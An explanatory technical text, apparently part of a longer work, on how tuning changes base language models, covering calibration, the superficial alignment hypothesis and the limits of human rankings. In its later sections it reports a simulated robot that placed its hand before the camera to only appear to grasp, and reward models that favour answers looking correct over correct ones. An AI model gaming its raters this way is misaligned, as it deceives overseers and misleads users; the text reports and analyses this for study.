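Tuning can change a model's behaviour greatly while leaving the token probabilities at most positions unchanged. Suppose a base model and a tuned model write completions of 100 tokens and differ only in their probabilities for the first token. The base model begins with "What" 80% of the time and "The" 20% of the time, while the tuned model begins with "The" 98% of the time. After the same beginning, both models assign identical probabilities to every later token. Both continue "The" into an answer and "What" into a list of questions.

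Lin and colleagues' procedure would classify 99% of positions as unshifted. Akgül and colleagues' reversed procedure would give the same result, because the tuned model would continue the list of questions once the base model had started it. Yet under greedy decoding, the tuned model always answers and the base model never does.

The share of unshifted positions also depends on the length of the completion. If a change in behaviour shifts only one position, 90% of positions are unshifted in a completion of 10 tokens, 99% in one of 100 and 99.9% in one of 1,000. Long mathematical solutions therefore tend to give high percentages.

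Summing the KL divergence over all positions works better. The first position contributes 1.48 nats and the other 99 contribute nothing, so the total would be 1.48 nats for a response of any length. The average over the 100 tokens is 0.015 nats, which would again look negligible.

Even the total doesn't show what changed. Suppose every completion was an answer both before and after training, and training only raised the probability of opening with "Sure" instead of "Certainly" from 20% to 98%. The KL divergence would also be 1.48 nats. Someone still has to read the completions to find out whether the model now answers more often.

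Experiments that swap tokens between models confirm that small changes can have large effects, again for verifiable-reward training. Meng and colleagues let the base model write but took the next token from the trained model wherever the JS divergence was high. With SimpleRL, about 38 substitutions per response, or 3.9% of tokens, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Inserting about 29 of the base model's tokens per response lowered the trained model's accuracy to 8%. Most of the inserted tokens looked to a human reader like reasonable alternatives. DAPO, which had improved the model much more, needed about 280 substitutions per response, or 7.8% of tokens.

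Akgül and colleagues report that replacing the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two differed reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. The design nearly guarantees this. Both models used greedy decoding and their tokens already matched everywhere else, so the replacements produce the trained model's own response almost word for word. Their control experiment is more informative, because random alternatives at those positions did no better than the base model, which shows that the particular token matters.

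*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) shows the effect of the first token alone most clearly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with verifiable rewards and tested it on 120 AIME problems, with 16 responses to each. Training raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem", whereas the base model opened in many different ways, often by calculating at once or continuing the text of the chat template. The researchers then made the base model begin with "Alright" and write the rest itself. Setting that one token, in responses that typically ran to thousands, raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training.

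Tokens after the opening also contributed to the gain. When the researchers also used the trained model's preferred token at every later disagreement, accuracy reached 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain. They had replaced about 4% of tokens, and the base model sampled the rest. This design did not guarantee the result, because the sampled tokens could differ from the trained model's response. When the researchers kept the opening but inserted the base model's own most probable token at each later disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Most of the later benefit therefore came from the trained model's choices rather than from less random sampling.

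These accuracies measure whether a solution is correct, not whether the model answers at all. But a first token that separates an answer from a list of questions should influence what follows at least as much as "Alright" influences a solution. The sparsity results show that a training method can greatly change behaviour by altering the probabilities at relatively few points, so they do not show that the shift from continuing text to answering questions is small.

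### Calibration before and after tuning

Training can also change a model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often its answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) shows that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but much less so after post-training.

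Multiple-choice questions make calibration easy to measure because one token, such as "B", is the whole answer. For free text, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" would count as the same answer. If 35 of the 50 responses name Canberra, the model's confidence in it is 70%. They put five worked examples in every prompt to give the base models a clear format to follow, so the test measured which answer a model gave rather than whether it answered.

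They ran over 650 such tests on base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, using trivia, factual questions and mathematics. Nearly all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the tuned models were not, usually because they were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues trace the calibration of base models to the pretraining loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on questions with two possible answers, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696 nats. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. If this correction is easy to learn, pretraining should find it. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss. They assume that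 pretraining finds the corrections that are easy to learn, and they have partial theoretical support and experimental evidence for this.

A reward for correct answers instead favours always giving the best guess. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model's best guess is right 70% of the time. If the model gives that guess 70% of the time and the only alternative 30% of the time, its average reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it always gives the best guess, its average reward is 0.70. Maximising the reward therefore pushes the probability of giving that guess to 100%, even though the guess is still right only 70% of the time. A KL penalty keeps the probability below 100% but doesn't remove the incentive.

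One comparison in the study helps separate the effects of preference training from those of demonstration tuning. It uses three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one tuned on demonstrations, and one tuned on demonstrations and then with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because demonstration tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO does not. But the comparison covers only one family of small models, and DPO is only one way to train on preferences. The theory also doesn't predict that every model trained on preferences will be miscalibrated, only that such training doesn't guarantee calibration.

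Even without tuning, base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer among the 50 responses was almost always right, but its share was often far below 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model can correct its confidence only if it can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing, which is hard when the answer depends on a long calculation.

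Base rank can miss a loss of calibration entirely, because a model can become badly overconfident about facts without any change in its most probable tokens. If training raises the probability of "Canberra" from 75% to 97%, the token is still the first choice, so the position counts as unshifted. The JS divergence is also zero with Meng and colleagues' 70% cutoff.

Some loss of calibration is intended in the choice between answering and continuing, because raters who prefer answers want the model to depart from the frequencies of web text. The same training can also make the model more confident in "Canberra" than the evidence supports, which raters are not asking for.

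## Whether the base model could already answer

Once an answer has begun, a base model and its tuned version mostly rank the same token first. One explanation is that the base model could already answer, and tuning mainly gets it to do so. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, call this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means any tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. They propose that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". For example, a base model sometimes continues a question the way an FAQ page would, by answering it. If the hypothesis is right, tuning makes it do so nearly every time.

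If the base model could already answer questions, a small number of examples should be enough to make it do so. Zhou and colleagues made a model called LIMA by tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 demonstrations and no rankings. They took 750 of the demonstrations from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the others themselves. Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models, including GPT-4 and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as DaVinci003's in 65%. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on 52,000 demonstrations.

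These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour. DaVinci003 also started from a different base model, so the comparison can't show that rankings are unnecessary. Most of the test prompts came from colleagues of the people who had written training prompts, and the researchers acknowledge significant contact between the two groups. They also didn't test LLaMA without tuning, so the study doesn't show how often it would have answered anyway. But a thousand examples can hardly have taught the model everything it needed to plan trips, give parenting advice and write recipes. In a small sample of 20 responses to prompts with formats unlike any in the training set, 16 met the prompt's requirements.

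The hypothesis is that the base model already knows the facts, can already match a response to a question, and already has skills such as solving a problem in several steps. The evidence is much better for the first two claims than for the third.

### Knowledge

Lin and colleagues measured base ranks and found that the facts in a tuned model's answers tend to appear at positions where the base model would have chosen the same token. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) instead looks inside the network, comparing the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, some of which include a false statement about which option is correct. The researchers measured how much each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, affected the model's choice.

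Of the ten heads that mattered most for retrieving the answer, nine were the same in both versions, and the sizes of their effects had a correlation of 0.96. Of the ten that mattered most for carrying the false statement forward, seven were the same, with a correlation of 0.68. Post-training had changed almost nothing about how the model retrieved answers, but had made it more responsive to an opinion in the prompt. This evidence comes from one fairly small model and one kind of question, but it is more direct than a comparison of outputs.

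Tuning can also make knowledge harder to retrieve. Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name. The base model Mistral 7B, given some examples in the prompt, correctly named Meta, but the officially tuned version answered that the name had not changed.

Some knowledge does come from tuning. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ends. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. The base model got 8 direct and 12 two-step questions right. After tuning on the direct questions and their answers, it got 65 and 37 right. The 65 mostly reflects memorised answers, but the model had not seen the two-step questions,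 so the rise from 12 to 37 suggests it could make some use of the new facts.

In another test, Raghavendra and colleagues put a description of the event, which contained the answer, into the prompt. The base model answered 49 of the direct questions correctly, while a version tuned on multi-step questions about older events answered 86 correctly. The base model's low score can't be due to missing knowledge, and it probably came at least partly from responses that didn't give an answer. The researchers told GPT-4o, which graded the responses, to mark a response wrong if it merely discussed the subject of the question.

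### Matching a response to its question

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested whether base models already connect requests with suitable responses. Using pairs from Alpaca, a public set of demonstrations, they measured how often a model gave the response paired with a request a higher probability than the response to another, randomly chosen request. Guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 7B favored the paired response 80.4% of the time as a base model and 77.4% of the time after tuning on LIMA's demonstrations. For OLMo 7B, an early model from Ai2, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning did not improve the models' ability to match responses to requests.

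This test is easy in one respect, because a random response is usually about a different subject, so a model can pass without being able to tell "Canberra" from "Sydney". It is hard in another, because it compares the probabilities of whole responses. Every additional token lowers the probability, so a short response to the wrong request can get a higher probability than a long response to the right one. The 80.4% may therefore understate how well the base model matches responses to requests.

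A model can also pass the test without answering. After the question about Australia, it may assign "Canberra" a far higher probability than a recipe for tiramisu, but assign further quiz questions a higher probability than either. If so, tuning would only have to make responses in general more probable. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by tuning base models on LIMA's responses with the requests deleted, so that nothing in the training data showed which response went with which request.

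They then gave the requests from AlpacaEval to these models and to models tuned on a single narrow task. A model judge compared each model's responses with those of the same base model tuned on LIMA in the ordinary way. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Change to the base model | Llama 2 7B win rate | OLMo 7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Tuned on responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
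| Tuned on maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Tuned on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Tuned on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Tuned on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Tuned on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three handwritten rules, no tuning | 24.4% | – |

Tuning on responses alone did nearly as well as tuning on full pairs. To see how this is possible, suppose the base model follows the question about Australia with an answer 20% of the time, other text almost 80% of the time, and a tiramisu recipe one time in a million. If tuning makes everything that reads like a response 100 times as probable relative to other text, the share of answers rises to 96%. The recipe's share also rises, but only to about five in a million. The base model's probabilities already connect Canberra with Australia, so tuning doesn't have to teach that connection.

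Hewitt and colleagues checked two simpler explanations. Some responses begin by repeating the request, which would reveal what request they answer, but fewer than 10% of LIMA's do so. Removing most of this repetition left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged, at 43.3%. The prompts also contained the labels "user" and "assistant", which might have led the base model to treat the text as a conversation. With "A" and "B" instead, Llama 2's win rate was 41.8%.

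Tuning on narrow tasks gave more surprising results. A model tuned only on maths problems answered general questions in ordinary prose, although it often ended with four hash signs and a number, as every solution in its training set did. Models tuned on chess games were the exception, and responded to almost every request with a chess game, possibly because the opening moves are so predictable that the models learned to begin with them whatever the prompt.

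If such different kinds of tuning all produce answers, the necessary change may be simple. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues wrote a set of rules by hand and combined them with the base model at every token:

P(token) = P_base(token) × P_rules(token) / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules give each token a score, and its weight is e raised to that score, so a score of 4 multiplies a token's probability by about 55 relative to a token with a score of 0. One rule raises the score of the end marker as the response gets longer. Another changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for instance lowering the scores of "I" and of the angle bracket used in the prompt's markers. The third penalises any token already in the response. With all three rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons. Dropping any one of them reduced this to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

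None of these rules depends on the content of the request, so the base model must have supplied the connection between request and response. The responses were of modest quality, though. Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the three sample responses they print a really good answer, and the model used for comparison was itself small and tuned on about a thousand examples.

The base model's 2.4% may also understate its ability, because the study used greedy decoding for all its models. Under greedy decoding, a model that answers in 40% of its samples might never answer. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that the base model alone could follow instructions with suitable decoding settings.

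### Prompting and steering a base model

If a base model can match responses to questions, the right prompt should be enough to make it act as an assistant. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that described a helpful and honest assistant in general terms and then gave three example requests and responses. They called the method URIAL and tested it on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 scored the responses to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the responses to 200 harmful requests for safety. The table shows the averages over all six qualities.

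| Version | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with a simple template | 2.90 | – | 3.33 |
| Base model with plainly written examples | 3.18 | – | – |
| Base model with URIAL's three examples | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
| Official tuned version | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The prompted base models matched or beat the tuned versions in two of three cases. In the third, Llama 2 7B, the tuned version's lead came almost entirely from safety. Without the safety score, the prompted model averages 4.34 and the tuned one, which Meta had trained on both demonstrations and rankings, averages 4.36.

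Most of the improvement came from the style of the responses. The simple template already got the base model to respond consistently, and adding plainly written examples raised the average by only 0.28. URIAL's examples restate the question in an engaging way, give a numbered list of points, and close with a friendly summary. Lin and colleagues modelled this style on ChatGPT, and they attribute its frequent use of lists to training on human feedback. The prompt therefore included some of what another model had learned from human raters, so the experiment only partly tests how well a model can answer without rankings.

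Later tests were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* applied URIAL to more base models and compared them with their official tuned versions on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, the prompted models were competitive, but only Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, which Lin and colleagues had also used, did about as well as their tuned versions. On the second turn, the prompted models did significantly worse, perhaps because the prompt contained no multi-turn conversations. LIMA's training set didn't contain any either, yet LIMA could hold a coherent conversation, and adding 30 dialogues to the training set improved this ability greatly.

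In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) changed the model's activations, the long list of numbers each layer produces for each token, instead of its prompt. They had tuned models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each one. They subtracted the average over the characters from the average for the model's default assistant to get a direction in the space of activations. Pushing a tuned model along this direction makes it less likely to leave its assistant role.

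The researchers tested whether this direction already meant something before tuning. They took it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, and Llama 3.1 70B, and added it to the activations of the base models at different strengths. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" 400 times for each strength. More of the completions described supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer mentioned a religious purpose. After "I would describe myself as", words such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful" became more common.

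Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant character comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that the idea of being an AI becomes attached to it later. This is good evidence that base models already represent something like a helpful person. But the experiment measured what kind of person the model's text describes, not whether the model answers questions, and a base model can write a therapist's profile page just by continuing a document.

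### Skill

The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from tasks with answers that one can check. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on growing numbers of demonstrations for mathematics, coding, multi-step questions and instruction following. If tuning only selected a format, performance should level off after a few examples. Instead, it kept rising, roughly as a power law:

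accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would make accuracy about 1.6 times as high. The law fitted the results up to the several thousand examples available for each task, though it has to break down before accuracy reaches 100%.

The researchers then sorted Llama 3 8B's errors on multi-step questions and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew, and they tracked the total number of mistakes more closely than formatting errors did.

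They also compared two versions of this model, each tuned on about 1,000 demonstrations. The version tuned on LIMA's general examples solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems, and the one tuned on maths problems solved 46.5%. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's responses 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24% of the time. Much of the evidence for the hypothesis, including LIMA's, consists of preferences like these, which can miss a large difference in skill.

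It is less clear that the additional demonstrations taught a new skill. Suppose a solution takes five steps, and the base model gets each step right 70% of the time. It then solves 17% of problems. If tuning raises each step's accuracy to 90%, it solves 59%. This could be described as learning to reason or as using an existing ability more reliably, and the benchmark score is consistent with both. It is similarly hard to tell which description fits reinforcement learning. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, opening with the single word "Alright" gave about a third of the gain that training gave.

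*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to separate superficial changes from deeper ones. It counts a change as superficial if one can reproduce it by adjusting only the network's last layer, which converts the internal state into token scores. Such changes account for much of what tuning achieves, especially in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but they were not enough on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K.

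Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that knowledge doesn't have to sit where the last layer can reach it. They propose to measure how much information one has to add to a model before it performs a task well:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

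The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples, or a small set of additional weights. On this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise require a very long program need only a short one when the program can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest length, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it.

For some tasks the limits are very low. The pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes, about the size of a photograph, raised it to 78.4%. Much larger programs improved the score only a little more, so reaching a higher score may take far more information.

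Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied the method to smaller models at different stages of training. With the best program they found, an untrained version of Olmo 3 7B solved 1.1% of the problems, and the pretrained version solved 67.6%. The pretrained version needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach that score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, post-training also raised the best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. These post-training results are partly due to the benchmark's training problems being in both models' post-training data.

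The growth that Raghavendra and colleagues observed fits this version of the hypothesis, since a higher score can always require a longer program. The hypothesis is therefore easier to defend, but it rules out less. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program has to be to count as superficial. Their results show that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs to solve grade-school problems, but that much of the remaining performance takes a long program to reach without post-training.

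### Questions and answers in the pretraining data

All this evidence depends on what the base models were trained on. Ordinary web text includes forums and FAQ pages, and a model that learned from them to match answers to questions would support the hypothesis. But if the developers added demonstrations to the pretraining data, the base model's ability to answer shows only that demonstration tuning happened earlier than usual.

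Developers now often include instruction data in pretraining. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) lists Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 as pretrained without such data, and Qwen2.5 as having received it late in pretraining. This would explain why the Qwen2.5 models answered bare maths questions so readily. Olmo 3 received instruction data in mid-training, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran most of their experiments on checkpoints from before that stage.

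*FineInstructions* (2026) goes much further and converts the pretraining documents themselves into requests and answers. For each document, a pipeline finds six suitable instruction templates and generates a pair from each. It then keeps a random selection whose total length doesn't exceed that of the original text, about three pairs per document. One of the resulting datasets has about 300 billion tokens, roughly 400,000 times as many as LIMA's training set. The word "Instruction" precedes each request, and "Answer" precedes each response. A model pretrained only on such data would almost never have seen a request without an answer after it, so it would answer for the same reason that an ordinary base model continues a forum thread.

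The experiments by Hewitt and colleagues hold up fairly well against the concern that base models had already seen instruction data. They had no guarantee that Llama 2's data was free of deliberate instruction data, so they repeated their main tests with OLMo 7B, whose developers had not intentionally included any, and reached similar conclusions. The data could still have accidentally included chatbot conversations that people had posted online. They mention that their base models used words such as "I" and "We" to refuse requests for no good reason. This may be a trace of such conversations, though people on forums also decline to answer.

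Newer models are more likely to have such examples in their training data, whether by accident or on purpose, and few developers publish enough detail about their data for others to check. The studies from 2023 and 2024 are therefore better evidence of what plain web text teaches a model than the same studies repeated on most current base models would be.

### What this means for rankings

These experiments used demonstrations, prompts, handwritten rules or changes to activations, and none trained an untuned base model on rankings. They show that a small intervention can get a base model to answer questions, but not that training on rankings alone can do so.

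In theory, rankings should be able to produce the change in the tiramisu example, where everything that reads like a response became 100 times as probable relative to other text. At the optimum of the training objective, a reward 4.6 points higher for such text has this effect when β is 1, and 2.3 points are enough when β is 0.5. The reward model wouldn't need to contain the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, or even information about which response belongs to which question, because the base model's probabilities already contain both. This may be one reason a reward model with 6 billion parameters could be used to train a language model with 175 billion.

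Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the model writes, which matters little for plain questions but a lot for difficult problems. Even when the model writes a correct solution, raters may choose a friendlier but less accurate response, as GPT-4o did with the maths problems. Rankings are therefore better at bringing out the base model's knowledge and its ability to match responses to questions than at building skills it uses unreliably.

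The rankings also contain far too little information to hold the facts in the model's answers. Ignoring ties, a ranking can carry at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible orders, which is 4.6 bits for four completions and 18.5 for nine. The 33,207 rankings behind InstructGPT's reward model therefore contain at most 19 to 77 kilobytes, depending on how many completions were in each, and less to the extent that the results were predictable. The prompts carry information of their own, but the models themselves wrote the completions. By the measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, that much information could be enough to change how a model responds to nearly every request.

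## What a ranking can and cannot specify

Rankings work best for goals that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. One example is the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged simulated robot. A person can't demonstrate the movement, because a human body is nothing like the robot's. A formula is possible but awkward to write. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours on one that combined the robot's backward roll with its height, its backward slide and the effort of its joints. A robot trained on this formula also learned to flip, but less elegantly than the one trained on less than an hour of human comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so they knew exactly what they wanted.

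Many qualities of text, like the backflip, are easier to recognize than to define. Nobody has a formula for tact, but most people can tell which of two condolence letters is more tactful. They can also judge whether a reply is relevant, or whether it gives the writer of a vague request such as "make this better" what they probably wanted. It is even easier to judge whether a completion answers the question at all.

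A comparison records only that a rater preferred one completion to another for one prompt. It doesn't record how good either completion was or the reason for the rater's choice, which limits what a model can learn from it.

### The best of a bad set

Adding the same number to all the rewards does not change the Bradley–Terry model's predictions. Raters only compare completions of the same prompt, so this number can be different for each prompt.

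Suppose a model writes four replies to a hard question about tax law, all of them wrong, and a rater ranks them from best to worst. The data look just like a ranking of four correct replies. With the rewards from the earlier example and β at 0.5, training raises the top completion's probability from 15% to 98%, whether that completion is the correct answer, as with the capital of Australia, or the least bad of four wrong ones, as here.

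The shift that Ouyang and colleagues applied to InstructGPT's rewards doesn't solve this, because it adds the same constant for every prompt and leaves each prompt's level undetermined. The robot experiments had less of this problem because the video clips that people compared usually began in different situations. The comparisons therefore linked those situations to each other and left only one constant undetermined.

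The missing constants don't affect the best policy, which depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. They matter when someone uses the reward to decide whether a completion is good enough to show a user, or to find the questions a model handles badly. A reward of 1.5 on one prompt and 0.5 on another doesn't show that the first completion is better. One network scores all prompts, so the levels may be roughly comparable in practice, but the loss doesn't ensure this.

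Absolute ratings would supply the missing level. InstructGPT's raters gave such ratings too, but the researchers trained the reward model on the rankings. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks, which is one reason to prefer comparisons. They also trained on exact scores from a program, which removes human inconsistency. Comparisons still worked much better for the robots, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. In Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

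Ratings have become more common now that models do much of the judging, as they do for open-ended chat in *Olmo 3*. A rating places the replies to every prompt on a common scale, though it is only as good as the model's judgement. Alternatively, every ranking could include a standard completion such as "I don't know". If all four replies about tax law ranked below it, training would make the model more likely to say it doesn't know. But this works only if the raters can tell that the replies are wrong.

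### Rankings without reasons

A rater who ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney" as the capital of Australia may be rewarding the correct answer or the one that looks correct. On an easy question these are the same answer, because the rater can check. Suppose raters compare a right answer with a wrong one in 100 pairs. They check 80 of the pairs and choose by appearance in the other 20, where the right answer looks better only half the time. A reward for being correct then predicts 90 of their choices, and a reward for looking correct predicts all 100. Collecting more comparisons of this kind would only add evidence for rewarding answers that look correct, which is the wrong reward.

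OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. For text, one could give raters a search engine, a way to run code, or a model that points out possible errors. Such help reduces the number of pairs that raters can't check, but rarely to zero. If it let the raters in the example check 96 pairs instead of 80, a reward for being correct would predict 98 choices, still fewer than a reward for looking correct.

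OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. This avoids some misleading rankings, but it also leaves the reward model with few examples from those subjects.

A ranking records which answer a rater preferred but not why, so even when raters have good reasons, the reward model may learn something else. A rater might prefer a hedged answer because the matter is uncertain, and the reward model may learn to favor hedging even when the answer is clear. OpenAI instructed its raters to reward humility about what one can know. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT wrote that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would almost certainly burst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters tended to prefer hedged answers and that the reward model picked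 this up.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, measured the effect of training a reward model on data that mix two reasons for preferring a completion. They used a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response.

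| Comparisons used for training | Harmful response scores higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Nobody chose how the mixed model trades off the two goals. The researchers didn't train a language model on these rewards, so the 25.1% doesn't measure how often a chatbot would give harmful answers. But it suggests that leaving out the reasons behind rankings can contribute to the problem.

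A rubric keeps the reasons separate by listing criteria that the judge scores individually. Developers can then decide how to combine the scores. For instance, they can prevent a high score for helpfulness from making up for a low one for harmlessness. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses four such criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* instead derives its criteria from people's preferences. A rubric derived this way is a guess about the raters' reasons, but people can read and correct it.

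Written principles do much the same in general terms. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges completions by a list of principles called a constitution. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this moves the problem to the principles themselves, since someone still has to combine people's views about them and decide what to do when two of them conflict.

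Neither rubrics nor principles help with what the judge can't check. A rater who doesn't know tax law but has to score a tax answer for correctness will still score how correct it looks. Better remedies are assistance for raters and, in subjects such as mathematics, programs that verify the result.

### Heads or tails

Some preferences are about a set of completions rather than any single one. Suppose users ask a model to flip a coin, and the base model reports heads 70% of the time and tails 30%. A fair coin would give 50:50, but neither reply is better, so both should get the same reward. Equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so the trained model stays at 70:30 whatever the value of β.

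To reach 50:50, the reward for tails would have to be higher by β ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 when β is 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.85 would require raters to prefer tails in 70% of comparisons. They have no reason to do so, and they don't know β or how often the base model reports heads.

Training could also make the imbalance worse. A sensible rater would call heads and tails a tie, but Ouyang and colleagues left ties out of the training data, so nothing would keep the two rewards equal. If the reward model happened to score heads 0.1 higher and β were 0.1, training would multiply the odds of heads by e, raising its share from 70% to 86%.

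The same difficulty arises with jokes, where a rater may rightly like a joke without knowing that the model tells it to everyone. Korbak gives the example of requiring that half of a model's texts mention women. A reward for a single text can't easily express this requirement because it applies to the whole collection. A developer could reward the rarer kind of text and stop training once the two kinds are balanced, but Korbak calls this unprincipled and notes that it doesn't extend easily to several requirements at once.

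The alternative he studies is distribution matching, in which developers specify a target distribution p and then train the policy π towards it. One method weights each sampled completion by p(y)/π(y) and compares the weight with a baseline, which is 1 if p's probabilities sum to 1. With a target of 50:50, heads starts with a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and tails with 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, so the updates make tails more probable. Once the model reaches 50:50, both weights are 1 and the updates stop. An ordinary reward has no such stopping point, because it doesn't depend on how often the model already writes the completion.

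Distribution matching requires someone to choose a target distribution, and rankings of single completions can't specify one. Raters could instead compare sets of completions, such as two lists of ten jokes, and so express a preference for variety. But they would have to read ten times as much for each comparison.

For many factual questions, users don't want a distribution of answers. If a model is 80% confident that a claim is true, replying "Probably" every time is better than replying "Yes" in 80% of conversations and "No" in the rest. The limit matters more when people want variety, or when a slight bias adds up over millions of stories.

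### Raters who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones, and the model starts by writing each kind half the time. The preference odds are 1.5 to 1 in favor of short answers, and training raises them to the power 1/β. With β at 1, 40% of the model's answers are long, matching the share of raters who prefer them. With β at 0.5, 31% are long. With β at 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and only 1.7% are long, even though 40% of raters prefer them.

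The pooled data don't show whether this is a bad result. The raters may be two groups with firm and opposite tastes, in which case 40% of people almost never get the kind of answer they want. Or every rater may be nearly indifferent and choose short answers 60% of the time, in which case little is lost. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater can't distinguish indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences, but that two comparisons per rater can, under mild conditions. If each rater makes the choice twice, nearly indifferent raters will split their votes 48% of the time, while raters with firm tastes never will. InstructGPT's contractors each ranked many prompts, so their data may contain this information, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the completion, not the rater's identity.

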